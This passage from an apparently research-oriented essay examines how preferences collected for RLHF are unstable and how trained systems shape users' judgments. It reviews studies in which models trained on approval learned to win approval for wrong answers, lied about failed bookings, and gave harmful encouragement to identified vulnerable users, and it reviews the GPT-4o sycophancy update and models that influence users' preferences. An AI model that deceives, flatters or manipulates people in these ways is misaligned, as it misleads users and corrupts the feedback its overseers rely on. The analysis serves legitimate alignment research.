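The opposing view is that people do have stable preferences, and that their answers vary because they are careless, tired or unsure. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this view. Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and that everyone has some fixed chance of error when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which people both choose the safe bet and price it higher, and d the share in which they do both for the risky bet. Let b be the share in which they choose the safe bet but price the risky one higher, and c the share with the opposite conflict. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

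$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

In the first experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits the data. The closest fit is p = 50%, where the two kinds of conflict should be equally common, but b was 42.5% and c was 3.1%.

This rules out only errors that are equally likely in both directions. A careless seller can ask far too much for a bet that might pay $16, but is unlikely to ask more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4. These errors would push up the price of the risky bet more often than the price of the other. Economists took an interest in these reversals after David Grether and Charles Plott wrote about them in 1979. The title of a later paper, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, states the objection.

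Repeating the questions helps distinguish the two views. Random errors should average out, while a conflict caused by the way of asking should return each time. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered everything three times, with only the last answers counting. Six of them still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, and the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. His pricing of the risky bet looks noisy, but all three prices were higher than his price for the safe bet.

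Even a persistent conflict could come from a stable ranking that one of the two methods distorts. If so, other ways of asking should agree on the ranking, and people who see the conflict should settle on one answer and stick to it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict to eleven of the students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after learning how a trader could exploit them. The trader could sell them the risky bet at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, and buy the safe bet back for less. The other two refused to change their answers. The nine who did may have been correcting a mistake, but the interviewers had pressed harder each time a student resisted, so the revised answers also depended on how the interviewers asked.

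Noise might explain Brehm's result too. Suppose a woman gives two toasters the same rating but likes one slightly more. She will probably choose that one, and probably rate it higher the next time, even if her preference never changed. Keith Chen and Jane Risen raised this objection in 2010. The remedy is a comparison group that gives both ratings before choosing. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's 2021 meta-analysis of experiments with such controls still found that choosing changes preferences.

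The simplest of these tests, asking the same question again, is easy to apply to AI training. Suppose 70% of annotators choose a flattering answer over a plain one. Either 70% firmly prefer the flattering answer and 30% the plain one, or each annotator would choose the flattering answer seven times out of ten. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.85 in both cases. But if the developer asks again, all the annotators with firm preferences will repeat their answer, while only 58% of the wavering ones will (0.7² + 0.3²).

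### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of disagreement in existing training data. They place answers on a spectrum by how much they reveal about a person's values. *Non-attitudes*, at one end, are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months earlier. *Constructed preferences*, in the middle, reflect things the person cares about but might have come out differently in another context. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay stable over time and across changes of wording, predict behaviour, and fit the person's other attitudes. The scheme also has a category for *measurement artifacts*, such as a rating from someone who misread the task.

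A single answer can't show where on this spectrum it belongs. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose asking again at another time, with different wording, with the options in a different order, or about a related case. Stability over time, for example, is the share of repeated items that an annotator answers the same way. On a 100-point scale, answers within 15 points of each other can count as the same. These checks can't detect when annotators interpret the question consistently but differently from one another, for example when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

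In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, the team found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

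These proportions describe 44 cases that the team selected because they were conflicts, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also relies on the researchers' own view of what people could care about. Some conflicts could also be cases of changed options, because PRISM participants saw replies from several models side by side at the start of a conversation. An ordinary greeting might have received a 10 next to a much warmer one and 100 next to a broken one.

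The other dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

The averages help to separate noise from the effect of wording. For two questions about how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out, as noise should. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, and adding more annotators wouldn't remove that gap. The wording may have swayed people. But a single researcher decided that the two requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have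 thought that a request to "rapidly increase reactivity" was more dangerous than one to "maximize reactor power output".

The paper's main claim is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Both figures come from PluriHarms. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. Each verdict was based on the majority view in repeated draws of five annotators. According to the appendix, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11 (7.3%), so only the sum of the two comes close to 18.6%.

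It is also doubtful that these figures measure inconsistency. PluriHarms never repeats a prompt, so the team took the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected in random sets of her ratings of the same size:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets}}$$

A ratio near 1 is supposed to mean that an annotator's ratings on a theme are no more structured than a random selection. But Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between prompts about self-harm will get a high ratio, and one who rates them all near 100 will get a low one. This could explain why "inconsistent" annotators gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), even if everyone's preferences were stable.

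The examples of people contradicting themselves are better evidence than these aggregate figures, and they matter for how developers treat disagreement between annotators. Li and colleagues want developers to treat it as information about the annotators' values. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should first check that each annotator answers consistently. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency leads to better reward models.

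### Beliefs about the system being trained

People's answers can also depend on what they think the system is capable of. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car steers perfectly, but not if it sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect the preferences people give. They asked participants to help improve a self-driving car by comparing 15 pairs of simulated drives. Each pair had a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

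Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group and used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, so in a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how far either video alone moved people from their ordinary expectations.

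These participants may all have wanted a quick and safe journey, and disagreed only about whether the car could manage the faster drive. In that case, the videos changed their reports by changing their beliefs about the car, and the participants did not construct a preference.

Feedback that depends on the policy in this way can be useful. Dandekar and colleagues also trained simulated agents to cross a grid with a cliff, using computer-generated preferences. For a perfect agent, preferences that assumed perfection led to an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for preferences that assumed half its moves would be random. When half its moves really were random, assuming perfection gave the worse result, −8.5 compared with −7.4. They suggest telling annotators about the agent's limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. The annotators' answers would then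 depend more on the policy and be more useful. But if a policy looks more capable than it is, annotators will approve of risks it can't handle.

### Training people to fit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, influence people on purpose. When people compare sequences of actions, the learning algorithm has to assume how they judge them. Most algorithms assume that people add up the rewards within each sequence, called the *partial return*. Others assume that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best available. The paper illustrates the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was a poor decision. Two people with the same attitude to money could therefore disagree about whether the winner did well.

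Participants learned a delivery game that took away one point for every move and gave one point for a coin and 50 points for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of routes. In one experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. In another, the researchers taught people to judge by one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. A third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

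Showing people the numbers and training them each brought their answers significantly closer to the intended rule (p < 0.01). Rewording the question had a small effect, which was significant only for immediate outcomes (p < 0.05). In a version of the game with chance events, a question designed to promote a third rule significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

These interventions could be described as better measurement or as one more influence on people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they change only how people express their preferences and leave the underlying reward function alone. That is plausible in their experiments, because they had taught participants the reward function and could compare it with what the algorithm learned. In most conditions, the interventions led to better learned rewards. But people trained to judge by partial return followed that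 rule more closely, and the algorithm learned worse rewards from their answers than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial-return comparisons. Getting people to conform to the algorithm's assumption therefore influences their reports, and it improves measurement only if it brings the learned reward closer to what they want.

The delivery game allows this check because everyone knows the points, but nobody has such a list for conversation. If annotators have no settled view about flattery and a developer asks them "Which reply shows better judgment?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?", the new question may help form the view that the developer then records.

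### When there was no earlier preference

A changed report and a changed preference both require an earlier preference. Someone who had no view about flattery until she had to choose on a form therefore fits neither description.

In the business-plan case, 70% of users but only 50% of outsiders chose the flattering answer. If the outsiders had never thought about the matter and were choosing more or less at random, the system may have given users a preference where they had none, rather than replacing a preference for plain answers. In that case, the outsiders' 50% doesn't show what the users really want. The figure might have been 65% if the developer had asked which answer was more encouraging, or 35% if the question had been which would help more in a meeting with a bank.

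A developer can still measure how much the policy affects the answers by asking everyone the same question and randomly assigning them to different versions of the system. But the result holds for that way of asking, and it can't show how far the system has moved people from an original preference if they never had one. Nor can anyone complain that the system overrode their preference. The developer can't appeal to Mill's access premise either, because there was no preference yet for these users to know. People without a settled preference may also be the easiest for a policy to influence.

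People rarely lack preferences altogether. The students in the gambling experiments presumably liked winning money and disliked losing it, but many had no settled view of how much a better chance of winning was worth compared with a bigger prize. Similarly, annotators may be sure that they want accurate answers but have no settled view of how much bluntness they would accept for the sake of clarity. Their feedback on accuracy can still guide training. For bluntness, the developer has to choose a way of asking, such as asking people after they have used both styles for a week. The developer needs a reason for that choice other than that people liked the result, because a different way of asking might have led them to like something else just as sincerely.

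## What trained systems have been shown to do to people's judgments and preferences

A trained system can talk to a person every day, whereas a questionnaire reaches her once or twice, so the system has many more opportunities to influence what she says and what she wants. Researchers have tested whether trained systems have this influence, but the experiments vary in how much they can show. Some used real people and others simulated ones, most measured the effect within minutes, and only a few trained a system on people's feedback. The two checks from the business-plan case help interpret the results: whether people who had never used the system would answer the same way, and whether its users would change their answers if they knew the facts.

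### Judges who approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained for approval gets better at its task or only better at looking right. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

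Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read one, so those readers had to rely partly on the model's argument.

The training reward came from other people's earlier judgments or from a rule that imitated them. For the passages, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward was given for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

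Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model, from 47% to 70% with the Chatbot Arena one, and from 30% to 48% for programs. With the first reward model, judges were mistaken about 58.5% of all answers after training, up from 42.9% before and above the 50% expected from random guessing.

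This is a case of changed reports. The judges wanted to find the right answer, and Wen and colleagues paid them twice as much when they did ($3 instead of $1.50 for each passage question). But after the model was trained, the judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated figures, and a judge replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The judges didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes for the passages both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

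In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this experiment, which they had intended to build on. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. They found that the code cut every passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers because it was given none of the passage.

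Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original version. To test whether the newer model alone explained the gain, they kept it but cut the passages again. The model then learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

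The replication covered only one of the three versions, and the team didn't repeat the human evaluations. They noticed that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but didn't retrain the programming model. They report that Wen's team defended the reward models' limited information as part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too. The replication team accepts that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and disputes only how much ordinary training on annotators' judgments leads to misleading behavior.

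The model learned to argue instead of answer because the passages were truncated, but real judges still accepted its arguments. Wen's results therefore show that a policy can learn to win approval for wrong answers when it can't find the right ones and the reward model can't check them. They don't show how often this happens in well-run training. The same conditions can arise without truncation when questions are too hard for both the model and its judges, so developers should worry most about those questions.

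### Training on the ratings of users

Wen's experiment gave the model no information about its judges. A conversation does give a system information about its user, which makes her easier to please by dishonest means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see what they would learn. Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the failed replication, so the criticism of Wen's experiment didn't come from someone who doubted the underlying risk.

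Other language models simulated all the users in this study, playing people who asked for help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, emotional support or a political opinion. The team collected ratings of the current policy's replies, trained the policy on those ratings, and repeated the process with the new policy. Conversations lasted one or two turns. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in most settings, but within a few rounds it learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded and to endorse harmful plans when users wanted encouragement.

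In the emotional-support setting, the team then made most of the simulated users give sensible feedback and a small minority reward harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the policy learned to identify them from what they had said about themselves, and gave them harmful replies while treating everyone else appropriately. A developer who read fifty randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group (0.98⁵⁰). Public tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

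Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour in the emotional-support setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the policy switched from lying about failed bookings to discouraging users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. Training on longer conversations, which in theory should make manipulation worse, did not significantly increase harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence that longer conversations are safe.

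In the terms used here, the false bookings changed users' reports, since a user who knew the truth would withdraw her thumbs-up. In the emotional-support case, training changed the options. The vulnerable users were ready to reward harmful encouragement before training began, and the researchers' instructions to the simulator kept them that way. Training taught the policy to offer them what they already approved of. The developer can't take their approval as a sign of benefit, but this was already true before training. The simulated users could not develop new tastes over months of use, because each conversation started from scratch.

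Williams and colleagues say that a version of their study with real users would be expensive and might be unethical. The closest real counterpart is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, though it was not designed as an experiment. OpenAI believes that a new reward based on users' clicks, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

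OpenAI had also tested the model on a small group of users before the release. They seemed to like it, and it did well on the automated evaluations, none of which tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

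The episode involved real people and training on their feedback, but it provides little evidence about whether their preferences changed. Many users may have liked individual replies but disliked the pattern once they had seen enough of it, or most may have liked the model while a minority objected. OpenAI's accounts don't report what the same people thought at the start and a week later, and the model was public for only a few days, which left little time for it to change anyone's tastes. The accounts do show that user approval was misleading when the company relied on it.

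### Assistants that argue for one side

To find out whether a system changes what people think, researchers have to measure something other than people's ratings of the system. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in another. The researchers deliberately chose a strong bias to see what such a tool could do.

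People who wrote posts with an assistant that favoured social media were twice as likely as a control group, who wrote alone, to argue that social media was good. An assistant with the opposite slant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assistants moved survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would put the average person in a treated group at about the 58th percentile of the control group.

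Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and people who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's side. Few participants noticed the bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the discussion, in case people felt bound by their answers. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, and found that the assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Comparing remembered views with current ones would therefore have understated the effect. A developer who wants to know what users preferred before they used a system can't rely on asking them to remember.

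The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant changed people's preferences or only their beliefs. Whether social media is good for society depends partly on facts, and the assistant may have reminded people of real advantages they had overlooked. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the best arguments on both sides and asking again. If the groups then agreed, the assistant had changed their beliefs. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, because the assistant influenced posts from the first sentence rather than gradually. They suggest that people may also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, which would fit the view that people construct preferences while answering.

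*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* later reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on issues closer to what people want from their government. The topics included the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the task, participants' attitudes had again moved towards the assistant's position. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke or peculiar to social media. But someone may turn against the death penalty because she now doubts that it deters crime, so it is still unclear whether the assistant changed what people want or only what they believe.

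Neither study trained its assistant on participants' feedback, and both measured attitudes soon after the writing. Some of these shifts may fade. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which studies gender bias in writing with predictive text, notes that exposing people to examples that contradict stereotypes can briefly change their implicit biases, but that lasting change is difficult. Weaker attitudes and beliefs also respond more readily to new evidence, so an opinion about social media that changed in six minutes may change back just as easily.

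### Advice that takes the user's side

The business-plan example raised the possibility that people come to want praise after months of receiving it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports the most relevant experiments on flattery. The researchers first compared eleven language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

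In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers left participants with less prosocial intentions, yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and a chatbot tells her she was right. If she is then less inclined to make peace, she may have come to believe her sister was at fault, or she may care less about the relationship. Hearing her sister's side would help show which had happened. If she then wanted to apologise, the chatbot had misled her about the quarrel but had not changed her wish for a good relationship.

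People rated the flattering answers highly after a brief encounter, so they didn't need months of exposure to like them. Training on these first impressions can therefore push a policy towards flattery even if nobody's preferences change, and the researchers warn of this incentive. The experiments didn't train a model on the ratings, though, and they don't show that flattery makes people want more flattery. They measured people's willingness to return, but not who returned or what they wanted by then.

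### Writing that stops sounding like the writer

People may also accept a result that differs from what they would have said unaided. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use one however they liked. In the second group, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model generate any of it, and 27 relied heavily on the model.

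Heavy users produced a 68.9% higher proportion of essays that took no side than the control group. They said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. Lighter users closely resembled the control group in what they wrote and how they felt about it. This suggests that access to a language model does little by itself, and that the effect depends on letting the model do the writing.

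The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, which weakens the comparison with heavy users. People without a firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though the people who barely used the model would dilute any effect. The satisfaction finding is also limited by sample size. With groups of 27 and 45, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so a moderate loss of satisfaction could have gone undetected.

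Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second study. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with expert comments and the students' own revisions. They asked three language models to revise the first drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. This happened even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. In one case, a model changed a student's claim that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages into a claim that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages.

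The 2021 students never saw these revisions, so their opinions can't have changed. But a writer who accepted that correction without noticing the change in meaning would have reported the opposite of her opinion. AI may already be altering the judgments that institutions collect in a similar way. A detection tool classified 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as written by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues examined papers that had received one such review and one written by a person, and found that scores in the AI-written reviews were one point higher on average. Some of the written feedback that developers collect from users may likewise express opinions that came from a language model rather than the user.

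### Effects that outlast the advice

A system's effect on people is unlikely to alter their later feedback about anything else if it ends when they stop using the system. A few experiments have therefore tested whether the effects of biased advice last after the advice stops. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people sorted images for a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. In the second, participants then did the task without help and kept making the same kind of error.

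*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment that is closer to a feedback loop. Participants judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad. They first completed 150 trials on their own and showed little lasting bias. In 300 more trials, they gave an answer, saw a biased algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of those where it matched. The study reports that interacting with the algorithm increased participants' own bias.

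Both tasks have right answers, so these are changes in people's accuracy, not their preferences. They matter for the mixed case in the business-plan example, where users bring a false belief from earlier conversations to a comparison that contains no error. A developer who tested only the new answers for accuracy would miss that false belief.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged stereotypes made them less so. The study compared choices made before the recommendations with choices made with them, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted afterwards.

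Most evidence of effects over months is indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues (2024) suggesting that people have begun to use the vocabulary of language models when they speak. Accepting on-screen suggestions can't explain a change in speech, but adopting a word doesn't show that someone's preferences have changed. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use that measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Dependence on a chatbot could well change what people want from it, but measuring dependence doesn't show which answers they would now choose.

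### Whether anyone has shown the full loop

In the full loop, training on human feedback produces a policy, the policy changes what real people want, and their new preferences train the next policy. Each study covers part of this loop.

| Study | People | Training on feedback | When the researchers measured the effect | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 45 real judges | Yes, on other people's earlier judgments or an imitation of them | During one-off judgments | Reports |
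| Williams and colleagues | Simulated | Yes, repeatedly | Within one or two turns | Reports or options, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Real users | Yes, among other rewards | Over a few days | Unclear |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 real writers | No | In the same session | Attitudes, through beliefs or wants |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions* | 1,604 real participants | No | After a brief encounter | Intentions, through beliefs or wants |
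| Abdulhai and colleagues | 100 real writers | No | In the same session | What people wrote |

None of these studies demonstrates the full loop. Williams and colleagues repeatedly retrained a policy on feedback about its own replies, but the feedback came from simulated users whose preferences couldn't change. The writing and flattery experiments measured changes in real people, but they didn't establish that people's preferences had changed, and nobody trained a system on the new attitudes. Even the study of feedback loops stopped at people's altered judgments, without training a system on them. A study of lock-in examines the loop through observational data on chatbot usage, without assigning anyone to a system.

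A company that already trains on its users' reactions could run the missing experiment. Meta, for example, randomly assigned users to chatbots trained with different weights on "Love" reactions. It could have kept each group on its assigned chatbot for three months, then asked both groups to choose between the same new pairs of replies, with any facts they needed to judge them. A difference between the groups' choices would be evidence that the chatbots had changed what people wanted. Meta could then have fitted a separate reward model to each group's choices and trained a policy on each. If the group that had used the bubblier chatbot made choices that led to a bubblier policy, the experiment would show that a chatbot can change users' preferences in ways that shape its successor. The size of the difference between the two policies would show how much this effect matters.

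## Which of a changing person's preferences should count

Suppose Meta ran that experiment and found that three months with the bubblier chatbot had made people want bubblier replies. Meta would then have two sincere answers from its users about what they want, one from before the change and one from after, and would have to choose which to train on.

Carroll and colleagues give a simpler case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to overrule either her earlier instruction or her later one.

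### A decision process in which the reward can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a problem as a *Markov decision process*: a set of states S the world can be in, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in, and give each cognitive state θ its own reward function. The result is a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*:

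$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\ \{R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

An action can now change the person as well as the world. The same step can also get different scores under different states of mind θ, including ones the person isn't in. For example, someone can say today how she would rate being shown conspiracy videos if she came to believe them.

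A policy is best under R_θ, the person's reward function in state of mind θ, if it has the highest expected total of R_θ. A state of mind is reachable if some policy could bring the person into it. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward functions of all reachable states.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores are:

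| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he wants the system always to show it, even if he later stops being one, so no policy is best by both sets of scores.

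Treating θ as part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't help anyone decide which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either assumes each moment should be scored by the person's state of mind at that moment, or leaves the choice open. Once someone has made the choice, the problem reduces to an ordinary decision process, as long as the state records the whole history.

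### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. Each is the expected value of a sum, which the system maximises. The score that θ gives to step t is r_t(θ), the number of steps (the horizon) is H, and the *baseline policy*, which here always does nothing, is π_noop.

| Objective | Formula | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it |
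| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People judge better in hindsight |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | If later preferences don't count, the system has no reason to change them |
| Natural-shift reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_t(\theta)$ | People should count as they would have become without the system |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, using only policies under which preferences evolve as they would under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Real-time reward is safe once influence is impossible |
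| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$ for the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't profit from changing future preferences |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ for one chosen $\theta^*$ | Some state of mind may be the right judge |
| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ by every $\theta$, and not improvable for one $\theta$ without loss to another | No version of the person should be worse off because the system exists |

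An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it makes preferences evolve differently than they would under the baseline. This includes changes that are side effects, so the definition doesn't require showing that the system was trying to change anyone.

### Long and short horizons

Under the real-time objective, showing Bob the content costs 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one. Over two steps the gains and losses cancel out to 0, while doing nothing would have earned 20. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. (An appendix table lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the paper's main text agrees with the arithmetic.)

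If Bob lowers his score for the content from −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, the conspiracy theorist can raise his to 10,000, and the two could continue indefinitely. This weakens the defence of the objective that Bob would have scored the content lower than −100 if he had really minded.

Adding up scores from different states of mind assumes that they share a scale. If they don't, the total can favor influencing a person even when every version of that person prefers inaction. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state of mind, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, but influencing the person at the first nine steps and stopping at the last earns 185, because the influence turns a strict rater into a generous one. A chatbot trained on star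 ratings could also raise its total by making users more generous raters.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two cognitive states, no chance events, and an influence action that changes the person permanently. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. If, for some ε > 0,

$$\bar r(\text{after influence})-\max \bar r(\text{without influence})>\varepsilon$$

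then over a long enough horizon every best policy influences the person. The reason is that the cost of changing someone is paid once, while the gain keeps accumulating. If the change costs 1,000 points and gains 0.1 per step, it pays after 10,000 steps. Bob falls just outside the theorem because doing nothing restores him, but his case works the same way. The theorem doesn't imply that the influence is bad, since a tutor who gets a child to enjoy mathematics could meet the same condition.

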